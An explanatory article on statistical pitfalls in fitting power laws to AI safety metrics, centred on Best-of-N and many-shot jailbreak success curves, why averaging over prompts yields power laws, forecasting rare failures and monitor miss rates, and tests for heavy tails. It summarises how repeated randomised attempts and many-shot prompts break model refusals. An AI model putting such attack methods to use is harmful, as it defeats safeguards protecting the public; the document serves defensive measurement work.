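# Statistical pitfalls in fitting power laws to AI safety and risk metrics

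## Power-law curves, power-law distributions and where safety research uses them

A power law is a relationship in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Doubling the side of a square quadruples its area, whatever its starting size, so area follows a power law in side length with exponent 2. At the end of the 19th century, Vilfredo Pareto fitted a power law to the distribution of wealth, and scientists have since reported power laws for the metabolism of mammals, the populations of cities and the intensities of earthquakes.

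AI safety researchers began using the same curves in the 2020s. They mostly study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer can test a model on hundreds or thousands of questions before release, but the public then sends it billions. A researcher can measure the failure rate at scales that are practical to test, fit a power law, and extrapolate to scales that are impossible to test. This sometimes works well, but it can also go badly wrong, mostly for reasons that statisticians and ecologists encountered years earlier.

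### Relations and distributions

Two different things go by the name "power law", as White, Enquist and Green explain in *On Estimating the Exponent of Power-Law Frequency Distributions*. A power-law relation is a curve that links two measured quantities, y = a x^(-b). Each data point is a pair, such as the area of an island and the number of species living there. (Species increase with area, so b is negative in that case; most of the curves in safety research fall.)

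A power-law distribution describes how often a single quantity takes large values, so the data are a list of sizes with no second variable. The tail of the distribution, the part far from the typical value, falls as a power of size, with P(X > x) proportional to x^(-c), usually only above some minimum. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) contrasts city populations with human heights. Even the most extreme adult heights are within about a factor of two of the mean. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in 2000, but that figure is useless for most purposes because a large share of Americans live in cities hundreds or thousands of times bigger.

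The exponent is b for the relation and c for the distribution. Each is the slope, up to sign, of a straight line on a log-log plot, a graph with both axes logarithmic. Published exponents are easy to confuse with c because many researchers, including Clauset and colleagues, quote the exponent of the probability density, which is c + 1. Their 2.5 therefore corresponds to a c of 1.5.

City populations have a heavy tail, one that falls more slowly than any exponential. In an exponential distribution with mean 1, about one draw in 22,000 exceeds 10, and essentially none exceed 100. In a power-law distribution that starts at 1 and has c = 1.5, about 3% of draws exceed 10 and one in a thousand exceeds 100. The lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed, also has a heavy tail, although it eventually falls faster than any power law. It arises when many independent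 positive factors multiply together. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) illustrates this process with repeated rolls of dice.

Power-law relations and power-law distributions need different tests. For a distribution, the obvious method of fitting a straight line to a histogram of the sizes on logarithmic axes can give the wrong exponent. Clauset and colleagues tried this on 10,000 artificial values with a true density exponent of 2.5. One version of the method gave 1.39, while maximum likelihood, applied to the raw values, gave 2.50.

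Regression is a reasonable tool for fitting a relation, but the difficulty is describing the scatter correctly. In *On the use of log-transformation vs. nonlinear regression*, Xiao, White and colleagues (2011) discuss measurements of mammals' metabolic rate against body mass. A straight line through the logarithms gives an exponent of 0.74, while a curve through the untransformed numbers gives 0.91. The line is right if errors are proportional to the quantity measured, and the curve is right if errors are equally large everywhere. The mammal data strongly favoured proportional errors, and hence 0.74. Attack success rates fit neither description neatly because they are counts out of a fixed number of questions.

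The two kinds of power law are connected in safety research. Some questions are much harder for an attacker than others, and the distribution of difficulty across questions can produce a power-law relation between the number of attempts and success.

### What an exponent means

The curves that safety researchers fit most directly to attacks describe jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker makes N attempts on each of a set of harmful prompts (messages sent to the model), and a judge labels each response as a success or failure of the attack. The judge is often another language model, and people sometimes check its labels. The attack success rate at N attempts, or ASR@N, is the share of prompts on which at least one attempt succeeds. The survival rate, 1 minus ASR@N, is the share that the model still refuses after N attempts.

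Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with 159 harmful requests in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the researchers read every one it flagged. The attack success rate against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000.

If a survival rate follows a power law with exponent 0.4, every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by 10^(-0.4), or about 0.4. (The factor matches the exponent only by coincidence; an exponent of 1 gives a factor of 0.1.) If half the prompts survive 100 attempts, then 20% survive 1,000, 8% survive 10,000 and about 3% survive 100,000. With an exponent of 0.2, the factor is 0.63 and about 13% survive 100,000 attempts. An error of 0.2 in the exponent therefore changes the forecast at 100,000 attempts by a factor of about four.

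The exponent also depends on which quantity is fitted. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to −log(ASR), the negative natural logarithm of the success rate, instead of the survival rate. The two nearly agree when most attacks succeed. At a success rate of 90% they are 0.105 and 0.10, but at 41% they are 0.89 and 0.59. A line through the two Sonnet figures above has an exponent of 0.28 for −log(ASR) and 0.21 for the survival rate, so comparing exponents across papers requires checking what each paper plots on the vertical axis.

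### Why so many curves look straight

Taking logarithms of y = a x^(-b) gives log y = log a − b log x, so a power law is a straight line on log-log axes. But a plot that looks straight does not establish a power law, because many other curves also look straight over the measured range.

An invented example shows how little warning there may be that an extrapolation will fail. Suppose the survival rate is 100% at one attempt, and the local exponent (the slope of the log-log curve at a single value of N) starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in attempts. The survival rate is then 45% at 10 attempts, 16% at 100 and 4.5% at 1,000. A straight line on the log-log plot passes within 8% of all three points and explains 99.7% of the variance in the logarithms. With real data, noise would hide the discrepancy. At a million attempts, the line predicts a survival rate of 0.15%, but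 the true rate is 0.025%, a sixth of that. The line therefore overstates the model's resistance to attack.

Like the invented curve, the density of a lognormal is a parabola on log-log axes. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, the slope of that density changes by 2.3/σ² for each tenfold increase in size. For σ = 5 the change is less than 0.1, which is detectable in few datasets. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) notes that stretched exponentials, in which the exponent of e is itself a power of x, can also look like power laws over some range. It recommends a second plot in which only the vertical axis is logarithmic, so that an exponential appears as a straight line. If the data curve upwards (convex) on that plot and bend downwards on the log-log plot, the tail is heavier than an exponential and lighter than a power law.

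A common rule of thumb is that a power law should appear as a straight line over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. Attack data often don't meet this standard. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the Sonnet figures span two orders of magnitude on the horizontal axis but little more than half of one on the vertical axis.

### Fitting a curve and stating the doubt

Least squares finds the curve that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the data. Maximum likelihood finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Both methods return the best-fitting power law even when no power law fits the data well, so the fitted parameters alone do not show whether a power law was the wrong choice.

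The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by refitting the curve to many resamples of the data and measuring how much the results vary. It captures only the variation that the resampling reproduces. Hughes and colleagues resampled the attempts on each request but kept the same 159 requests throughout, so their error bars include chance variation in the attempts but not in the choice of requests.

A confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown, such as the exponent. If the model is right, 95% intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, and it is wider because it also includes the scatter of individual observations. Confidence intervals can be misleading if the model is wrong. In the mammal data, the two fits have 95% confidence intervals of 0.71 to 0.76 and 0.88 to 0.94, which do not overlap. In simulations with the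 wrong assumption about scatter, Xiao and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true exponent as rarely as 20% of the time.

### Extrapolations and the decisions behind them

The first use is the attempts curve. An attacker with more money can make more attempts, and a developer can use the fit to estimate what that attacker would achieve, without having to run the full attack. The estimate helps the developer decide whether the existing safeguards are enough or the product needs another layer, such as a limit on repeated requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also describes the same shape for models that make repeated attempts at mathematics problems. The curve's exact form is disputed, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that attack success does not follow a clean power law.

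Safety researchers also fit power-law curves to the effect of many-shot prompts. A shot is a worked example placed in the prompt before the final question, and a long prompt has room for hundreds. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that five examples of bad behaviour had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. They measured the effect by negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful response. A lower NLL means the response is more likely. A probability of 1% is an NLL of 4.6, and 10% is 2.3. Anil and colleagues reported that NLL falls as a power law in the number of shots, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the pattern on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. With an exponent of 0.4, ten times as many shots would raise a response's probability from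 1% to 16%. A developer can use such a curve to decide how long a prompt to accept. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), which proposes a rival curve, mentions another use, which is deciding how much fine-tuning (additional training on selected examples) a model needs before it stops picking up bad behaviour from its prompt.

The gap between testing and deployment is widest for rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a model gets through 1,000 test queries without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or three million failures in a billion queries. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled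 output shows the behaviour in question, and extrapolate the largest of these probabilities to bigger sets of queries. A prediction interval is better than a confidence interval for deciding whether to release the model, because the worst query among the billions is itself random.

The same difficulty arises in measuring the miss rate of monitors, the systems that read a model's output and flag misconduct. A good monitor misses so few cases that a test of ordinary size may not include a single miss, yet the miss rate matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether a model can act without a person checking its work.

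Capability forecasts extend a trend in what models can do, plotted against training compute or the date. Not all of these trends are power laws. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially, and it plots as a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. The two kinds of growth can produce very different forecasts from the same early data. A quantity that is 1 in year one and 2 in year two reaches 10 in year ten under a power law and 512 under an exponential. Developers and governments use such forecasts to decide when stronger safeguards must be ready. If the forecast date is too late, a dangerous capability arrives before the safeguards do, and if it is too early, the result is unnecessary spending and delay.

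## How averaging over prompts produces a power law in the number of attempts

The curve of attack success against number of attempts is the best understood of these power laws because its mathematics is simple enough to work through in full. On any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The power law appears only in the average over many prompts, and its exponent depends on how many prompts in the set have a very low chance of success per attempt.

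### The fit to repeated jailbreak attempts

Hughes and colleagues attacked eight text models, six that accept images and four that accept speech. Each attempt was a fresh random variation of the same request. They made up to 10,000 attempts per request in text and 7,200 with images or speech, and fitted

−log(ASR@N) = a N^(−b).

They simulated 100 runs by resampling the recorded attempts, averaged the success rate at each N, took the negative logarithm of each average, and fitted a straight line on log-log axes by least squares.

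Hughes and colleagues used logarithmically spaced values of N in their fit, because 90% of the whole numbers up to 7,200 lie above 720 and would otherwise dominate the regression. They also dropped the first five points. Both choices are reasonable, but different choices will give a somewhat different exponent.

The line fitted well for many models and all three input types. But b varies more than Hughes and colleagues suggest when they describe it as consistent across many models, with most of the variation in a. For text attacks, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, lists values of b from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini. Between one attempt and 10,000, that difference amounts to a factor of about nine in −log(ASR).

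Hughes and colleagues then fitted only the first 1,000 attempts and used the fit to forecast the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and at 7,200 for images and speech. The average errors were 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech. These are good forecasts of the success rate, but they look worse as forecasts of the share of requests still refused, which is what a defender cares about. GPT-4o refused only 11% of the requests after 10,000 text attempts, so an error of 4.4 points would be 40% of that share. The extrapolation also covered at most a tenfold increase in attempts.

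The forecasts also consistently underestimated the success rate on models where it ended up high. For some models, including GPT-4o, Hughes and colleagues noticed a slight downward bend in the log-log plot. The bend means that attacks were succeeding faster than a power law predicts, which would explain the low forecasts.

Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 showed the opposite pattern, a plateau at large N. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to their procedure, which stopped attacking a request as soon as the judge labeled a response a success. If a human reviewer later overturned that label, the request counted as unbroken even though it had not received its full number of attempts.

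### Why one prompt cannot follow a power law

Suppose that one attempt on one prompt succeeds with probability p. The chance that the prompt survives N independent attempts is

(1 − p)^N,

which is an exponential in N. With p = 0.01, the prompt has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The local exponent on a log-log plot is roughly Np, so it is 1 at 100 attempts and 10 at 1,000. No stretch of that curve resembles a line with a slope of 0.3 or 0.4 for long.

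Plotting −log(ASR) instead of the survival rate doesn't help, because the two nearly coincide once success is likely.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. Both assumptions still hold if the attacker draws a new random variation of the request each time. When Hughes and colleagues took text variations that had worked once and sent them again, they got a harmful response only about 30% of the time, so success depends on chance in both the choice of variation and the model's sampling. p is the average success rate over both. If the attacker learned from failed attempts, p would change during the attack.

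Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the curve for each problem separately and found the expected exponential fall for both harmful requests and mathematics problems. This result was almost certain for the mathematics problems, because the attempts were independent samples from an unchanging model. But it makes the power law more puzzling, since every individual curve is exponential even for the models whose average follows a power law.

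### Adding up the exponentials

The survival rate of a whole set is the average of the individual survival chances. If f(p) is the density of single-attempt success probabilities across prompts, then

survival rate = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

In the simplest case, every value of p is equally common, so f(p) = 1. The integral of (1 − p)^N from 0 to 1 is then exactly 1/(N + 1). For large N, this approaches a power law with exponent 1, even though no individual prompt follows a power law.

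A beta distribution allows more realistic mixtures. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1), where α controls the shape near zero and β the shape near one. Multiplying by (1 − p)^N just replaces β with β + N, so the integral has a closed form:

survival rate = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For large N, the second bracket approaches N^(−α). The survival rate therefore becomes a power law with exponent α, and β affects only the constant in front.

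With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the chance that a single attempt succeeds averages 9% across the prompts in the set. The table compares this set with the uniform set and with a single prompt at p = 0.01. The last column gives the average slope of the Beta(0.4, 4) curve between the previous row and the current one.

| Attempts | One prompt, p = 0.01 | Uniform set | Beta(0.4, 4) set | Exponent since previous row |
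|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 91% | |
| 10 | 90% | 9.1% | 59% | 0.19 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.0% | 26% | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 11% | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 0.01% | 4% | 0.40 |

If every prompt had the average p of 9%, only 0.007% would survive 100 attempts, but 26% do in the mixed set. The average predicts survival poorly because the easy prompts raise it and then drop out almost at once.

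The share of prompts with no success after N attempts is roughly the share with p below 1/N. A prompt with p far above 1/N has almost certainly succeeded by the Nth attempt, and one with p far below it almost certainly has not. In the Beta(0.4, 4) set, 30% of prompts have p below 1 in 100, and 26% have no success after 100 attempts. The corresponding figures are 12% and 11% for 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 attempts, and 4.8% and 4.2% for 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 attempts.

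In the same example, an attacker's first attempt succeeds on 9% of the prompts. Among prompts where the first 100 attempts have all failed, the next attempt succeeds on 0.38%, and after 1,000 failed attempts, on 0.04%. The success rate falls because the remaining prompts are the hard ones, which can make the model look as if it is becoming more resistant to attack even though no prompt has changed.

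The table also shows that this kind of power law appears only after many attempts. The exponent is only 0.19 over the first ten attempts and doesn't settle near 0.4 until about 100. Plotting −log(ASR) makes the early part of this particular curve much straighter but introduces a small bias. A line through −log(ASR) at 10 and 10,000 attempts has an exponent of 0.44. Extended to a million attempts, it predicts that 0.57% of prompts survive, when the true figure is 0.67%.

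### The two theorems

The argument uses only the beta distribution's behaviour near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this in two theorems, one for each direction.

Their sufficiency theorem starts from the distribution. Suppose that for small p the density behaves like a power,

f(p) ≈ C p^(b−1),

with C and b positive and with an error that shrinks faster than this term. Then, for large N,

−log(ASR@N) ~ C Γ(b) N^(−b),

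where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

The proof follows the threshold argument. Prompts with p well above 1/N contribute almost nothing to the integral, so only small p matters, and there (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). That leaves the integral of C p^(b−1) e^(−Np). Substituting u = Np turns this into C N^(−b) times the integral of u^(b−1) e^(−u), which is Γ(b). The survival rate and −log(ASR) agree in the limit because both are small.

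The necessity theorem runs the other way. If −log(ASR@N) ~ A N^(−b) for large N, then the density must satisfy

f(p) ~ [A / Γ(b)] p^(b−1) as p approaches 0.

So a true power law in the number of attempts is possible only if the left tail of the distribution is also a power law. If we measure a prompt's difficulty by 1/p, the average number of attempts needed to break it, then the share of prompts with difficulty above x falls as x^(−b). Difficulty therefore has a power-law distribution whose exponent c equals the b of the attempts curve, which connects the two meanings of "power law".

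All six exponents for text attacks are below 0.5. When b is below 1, the density rises without limit towards p = 0, and the theoretical mean of 1/p is infinite. In practice, the few hardest prompts determine the average number of attempts needed to break a prompt, and this average tends to grow with the number of prompts, so it isn't useful to report.

The necessity theorem requires that the density be continuous near zero and not oscillate wildly, and that no positive fraction of prompts have p exactly equal to zero. If 5% of prompts were unbreakable, the survival rate would level off at 5% instead of continuing to fall as a power law.

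A real test set also violates the conditions because it is finite. The survival rate on 159 requests is an average of 159 exponentials. Once N is far beyond 1/p for the hardest breakable request, the curve must either fall exponentially or, if some requests can't be broken, level off at their share of the test set. A power law can describe the curve only before that point. An attack that was starting to run out of hard requests would produce a downward bend like GPT-4o's, but so would a thinner left tail.

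### Success probabilities in real data

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on two datasets. The first was Hughes and colleagues' data on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. The second contained 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. These attempts came from Pythia, a family of small open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

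In both collections, the single-attempt success probabilities clustered near zero, with left tails that looked like power laws. The standard beta distribution extends to p = 1, but most of these models had a much lower maximum probability across problems, often only 0.01 or 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore added a third parameter for the maximum, after which the beta and the similar Kumaraswamy distribution both fit well.

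They also compared the exponent implied by the fitted distribution with the exponent from an ordinary line fitted to the attempts curve. The two agreed closely on the mathematics problems and less closely on the harmful requests. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect the sampling caused the weaker agreement. Hughes and colleagues sent attempts in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, so they did not collect a fixed number of independent attempts on each request.

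Stopping early throws away a lot of information, because each broken request gives only one number, the count of attempts before it broke. If that count is 50, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.0005 to 0.07, a range of more than a hundredfold. The mathematics data are much better evidence for the shape of the distribution, although even with them one can't distinguish between values of p well below 1 in 10,000. The power-law tail is therefore well supported for mathematics problems and plausible for jailbreaks. Some later measurements contradict it.

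Llama 3 8B is a useful test because its −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a left tail in its distribution of per-attempt success probabilities, p. The attack broke the model on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so no very hard prompts slowed the fall in the average. Mathematically, a distribution without a left tail should produce this faster fall. If p is uniform between 0.01 and 1, for instance, the survival rate eventually falls exponentially, at a rate set by the prompts with p near 0.01.

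The published figures for Llama 3.1 8B don't quite match, however. Hughes and colleagues report a success rate of 94%, not 100%, and describe a plateau where Schaeffer and colleagues describe a plunge. Most likely, the plunge comes from the automatic judge's labels and the plateau from the labels after human review. If so, correcting a few labels was enough to change the shape of the curve.

### The same effect in psychology

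Psychologists met this problem decades earlier. They fit power laws to improvement with practice and to forgetting over time, usually using data averaged over people.

Suppose that one person forgets half of what remains each day and another forgets 5%. Each person's retention decays exponentially, but their average retention falls by 27.5% on the first day and by only about 5% on the eleventh, because by then the person with the better memory accounts for nearly everything still remembered. A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that individual memories become more durable over time.

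The power law of practice turned out to be a similar effect of averaging. *Refining the Law of Practice*, by Evans, Brown and colleagues, describes how early work favoured a power law for response times, until later work traced it to averaging over participants whose own curves were closer to exponential. After adjusting for the greater flexibility of some candidate laws, the paper's own results supported a delayed exponential in a clear majority of the experimental set-ups. The delay matters because the largest gains from practice do not always come at the start.

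It has been harder to settle whether the power law of forgetting is an artefact of averaging. Critics had argued that it might be, and Wixted and Ebbesen (1997) accepted that all their earlier analyses had used averages over subjects. In *Genuine power curves in forgetting*, they examined individual people's forgetting curves and still found power curves. An average that follows a power law can therefore come from individual curves that do or do not follow one, and only individual data can distinguish the two cases.

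Murre and Chessa (2011) later proved, in *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting*, that averaging exponentials gives a power function for certain distributions of the learning rate. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) extends the analysis. Schaeffer and colleagues proved a closely related result for language models, with prompts in place of people and the single-attempt success probability in place of the learning rate.

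Critics of the forgetting curve suggested using a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the curves, so the average of exponential curves is still exponential. This would be the wrong remedy for attack data. In the Beta(0.4, 4) set, the geometric mean of the prompts' chances of surviving 100 attempts is 0.002%, while 26% of the prompts are still unbroken. The ordinary average misled psychologists because they wanted to know about individual minds, but a developer usually wants to know what share of harmful requests will survive, and the ordinary average is correct for that. It would still be a mistake to read its exponent as a law about how a model responds to repeated attack.

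### What the exponent describes

The exponent b measures how densely prompts cluster near a success probability of p = 0. That probability depends on the prompt, the attack, the model and the judge, so changing any of them can change b.

The prompt set has the most obvious influence. Suppose a benchmark leaves out the hardest 12% of the Beta(0.4, 4) set, which are the prompts with p below 1 in 1,000. Survival at 100 attempts drops from 26% to 17%, which might pass for an ordinary difference between benchmarks. At 1,000 attempts it drops from 11% to 1.4%, and at 10,000 from 4% to about two in ten million. The same model no longer shows a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that these tails exist partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty. They also suspect selection, because a clean power law attracts more interest than an untidy curve.

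A request's difficulty carries over at least partly from one model to another. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one needed, and the rank correlations were between 0.6 and 0.8 for most pairs of models, but only 0.3 to 0.5 for pairs that included a version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breaking. Similar exponents on different models may therefore reflect the 159 requests they share more than any common property of language models. But the exponent also depends on the model. On the same 128 mathematics problems, the fitted exponent rose from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.370 for the largest.

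The curve depends on the attack used, so measuring it with one attack does not show what a better attack would achieve. Hughes and colleagues found that randomly varying a request gave a steeper slope than resending the same request on every model. The form of the input also had a large effect. After 7,200 attempts on GPT-4o, the success rate was 87% with text and 56% with images. Adding a block of many-shot examples to the text attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274.

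The choice of judge can change the exponent, depending on how the judge's strictness varies across prompts. Hughes and colleagues counted a response as a success if it gave any information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. A stricter judge that rejected half of those successes on every prompt would halve each p. At large N, this would raise the survival rate of the Beta(0.4, 4) set by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.3, but leave the exponent at 0.4. If the judge instead rejected a larger share of successes on the hardest prompts than on the easy ones, this would change the shape of the left tail and therefore the exponent.

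The curve is effectively a count of prompts whose p is below a threshold that falls as N grows, so extending it from N attempts to 10N is a claim about prompts with p between 1/(10N) and 1/N. A test with N attempts per prompt yields few successes on these prompts, and often none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused about 35 of the 159 requests after 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues write that their trends suggest the attack may eventually break any request, but that this needs confirmation at much larger N. It would be true if those 35 success probabilities continued the same power law towards zero, but not if some were exactly zero. The test can't distinguish a p of zero from one in a million, because 10,000 failures on a request are about equally likely in either case.

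## Testing whether a heavy tail is a power law

If attack success follows a power law in the number of attempts, the difficulty of the prompts must have a power-law tail. We can therefore test the claim by examining the distribution of difficulty. Statisticians have spent decades developing tests for such tails, mostly with data on things like word counts, earthquakes and city populations. The same tests matter for the sizes of harms, because the expected harm from accidents and attacks depends heavily on how fast the tail falls.

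### Straight lines and high R-squared

Researchers who fit a straight line to a log-log histogram often report R², the share of the variance the line explains, as evidence of a power law. Clauset and colleagues tried several fitting methods on continuous values and on whole numbers, both with a true density exponent of 2.5. On the continuous values, the histogram fit gave an exponent of 1.39. The table gives each estimate with its standard error.

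| Method | Whole numbers | Continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| Line through histogram, equal bins | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.39 ± 0.05 |
| Line through histogram, logarithmic bins | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.19 ± 0.02 |
| Line through cumulative plot, equal bins | 2.37 ± 0.02 | 2.480 ± 0.004 |
| Line through cumulative plot, no bins | 2.570 ± 0.006 | 2.4869 ± 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood, continuous formula | 4.46 ± 0.03 | 2.50 ± 0.02 |
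| Maximum likelihood, whole-number formula | 2.49 ± 0.02 | 2.19 ± 0.01 |

The histogram methods are badly wrong. With equal bins, most bins in the far tail are empty, and the fit leaves them out because zero has no logarithm. Every remaining bin holds at least one value, so the tail looks heavier than it is and the fitted line is too shallow.

A cumulative plot shows the share of values at or above each size, and a line fitted to it estimates the exponent much better. But the error bars are far too small, because the usual formula assumes independent points and neighbouring points on a cumulative plot share almost all their data. On the unbinned plot, the estimate for the continuous data is more than 40 standard errors from the true exponent.

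Maximum likelihood can go wrong too. The continuous formula gives 4.46 when applied to whole numbers.

A low R² is good evidence against a power law, but R² is rarely low. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three cumulative plots looked roughly straight. A more basic objection is that a regression line usually isn't a probability distribution, because the cumulative share must equal 1 at the smallest size and least squares doesn't force the line through that point.

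### The standard procedure

Clauset and colleagues proposed a replacement with four steps: estimate the exponent, find where the power law starts, test the fit, and compare it with the fits of other distributions.

Suppose that n values x_i all lie above a minimum x_min, and that the tail falls as (x/x_min)^(−c). The logarithm of the likelihood is then

n ln c − n ln x_min − (c + 1) Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

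Setting its derivative with respect to c to zero gives

c = n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min), with a standard error of about c/√n.

The density exponent is 1 more than this, 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min), and its standard error is (exponent − 1)/√n, the same as the standard error of c. If x follows a power law, ln(x/x_min) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/c, so the estimate of c is 1 divided by the average logarithm.

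An invented list of losses of at least $1 million has ten entries, in millions of dollars: 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3, 3.0, 4.2, 7.0 and 30. Their natural logarithms add up to 10.44, so the estimate of c is 10/10.44 = 0.96, with a standard error of 0.30 and a rough 95% interval of 0.36 to 1.55. The $30 million loss accounts for 56% of the money but only a third of the sum of logarithms, which is why the estimate of c is steadier than the average loss.

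Ten values are still far too few. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50, and with ten the formula overestimates c by 11% on average.

The minimum is usually unknown. Setting it too low includes values that don't follow the power law, and setting it too high discards values that do. Clauset and colleagues try each candidate, fit c to the values above it, and calculate the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative plots of the data and the fit. They keep the candidate with the smallest distance. For the ten losses, with the minimum fixed at $1 million, the distance is 0.09. It occurs at the smallest loss, $1.1 million, because all ten losses are at least that large, compared with 91% under the fit.

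Reliably finding the minimum takes about 1,000 values above it, and only 8 of the 24 real data sets in the paper have that many. The tail can also be a small part of the data. For American cities, the fitted power law starts at about 52,000 people and covers 580 of 19,447 places.

The third step is to check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Clauset and colleagues generate thousands of artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the minimum and reuse the real values below it. They refit each artificial set from scratch and measure its gap from its own fit. Fitting a curve to data narrows the gap between them, so comparing the artificial sets with the original curve would give the real data an unfair advantage. The p-value is the share of artificial sets with a larger gap than the real data, and Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.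 About 2,500 artificial sets are enough to estimate p to two decimal places.

A high p-value is only weak support for a power law when the dataset is small. In their simulations with about 100 values or fewer, lognormal and exponential samples usually passed the power-law test too. The ten losses would pass easily, with p close to 1, partly because they are invented and so tidier than real data.

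The last step compares the power law with the exponential, the lognormal, the stretched exponential and a power law with a cut-off, which multiplies the density by e^(−λx) so that the tail eventually decays exponentially. For each value, the log of its probability density under the alternative is subtracted from the log of its density under the power law. The sum of these differences is the log likelihood ratio, and a positive sum favours the power law.

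For the ten losses, the sum against the best-fitting exponential is 3.9, which makes the data about 48 times as likely under the power law. But the individual differences vary a lot, and a test by the economist Quang Vuong accounts for this by dividing the sum by √n times the standard deviation of the differences, which gives 1.56. If the two curves were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this far from zero about 12% of the time. This is above the paper's 10% threshold, so the comparison is undecided.

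A power law with a cut-off needs a different version of the test because it contains the pure power law as the special case λ = 0. The pure form can therefore never fit better, and the test only shows whether the extra parameter improves the fit by more than chance would.

### Verdicts on 24 data sets

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had conjectured to follow power laws.

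| Support for a power law | Number | Data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Good: it fits and no rival is plausible | 1 | Words in *Moby Dick* |
| Moderate: it fits, but so do rivals | 10 | Bird sightings, blackouts, book sales, cities, religions, wars, citations, mathematicians' papers, protein interactions, terrorist attacks |
| Only with a cut-off | 10 | Wildfires, solar flares, earthquakes, surnames, web hits, web links, Internet connections, phone calls, email address books, species per genus |
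| None | 3 | Web file sizes, wealth, a metabolic network |

Seventeen of the 24 data sets passed the goodness-of-fit test. The seven that failed included the wealth of the 400 richest Americans in 2003, and wealth was the subject of Pareto's original fit. But passing rarely ruled out the alternative distributions. The lognormal remained possible for every data set except web file sizes, and Clauset and colleagues doubt that any test could distinguish it from a power law without an extremely large sample.

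Sample size also affected which data sets passed. None of the nine with fewer than 250 values in the tail failed, while three of the four with more than 10,000 did. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that large databases invariably make departures from such laws statistically significant. A test on 50,000 values may therefore reject a power law because of a deviation too small to matter, and a test on 60 values may miss a large one.

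Such deviations matter most in extrapolation. Clauset and colleagues point out that forecasts of rare, large events can differ enormously between curves that the data can't distinguish.

### Range, mechanism and the dispute over networks

In 2012 Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter argued in *Science* that most reported power laws have little scientific use. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Power Laws* quotes their main complaints, that the data are typically insufficient and that researchers know too little about the mechanism. Stumpf and Porter also wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of the power laws in the paper by Clauset and colleagues had failed statistical testing. That is an exaggeration, since 17 of 24 passed the basic test. The claim is closer to the truth if a power law must also fit the data better than rival distributions do.

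The point about mechanism is stronger, because a power-law tail may reveal nothing specific about the system. The sum of many heavy-tailed quantities tends to have such a tail if the quantities have infinite variance, though sums of lognormals eventually become normal. This objection applies less to the attempts curve than to most power laws, because averaging over prompts explains the curve. That still leaves open why the difficulty of prompts should have a power-law tail.

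Researchers have argued most fiercely about power laws in networks. A node's degree is its number of links, and a network is scale-free if its degrees follow a power law. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, traces the idea's popularity to a 1999 paper by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, who found the pattern in three networks and attributed it to new nodes attaching preferentially to well-connected ones.

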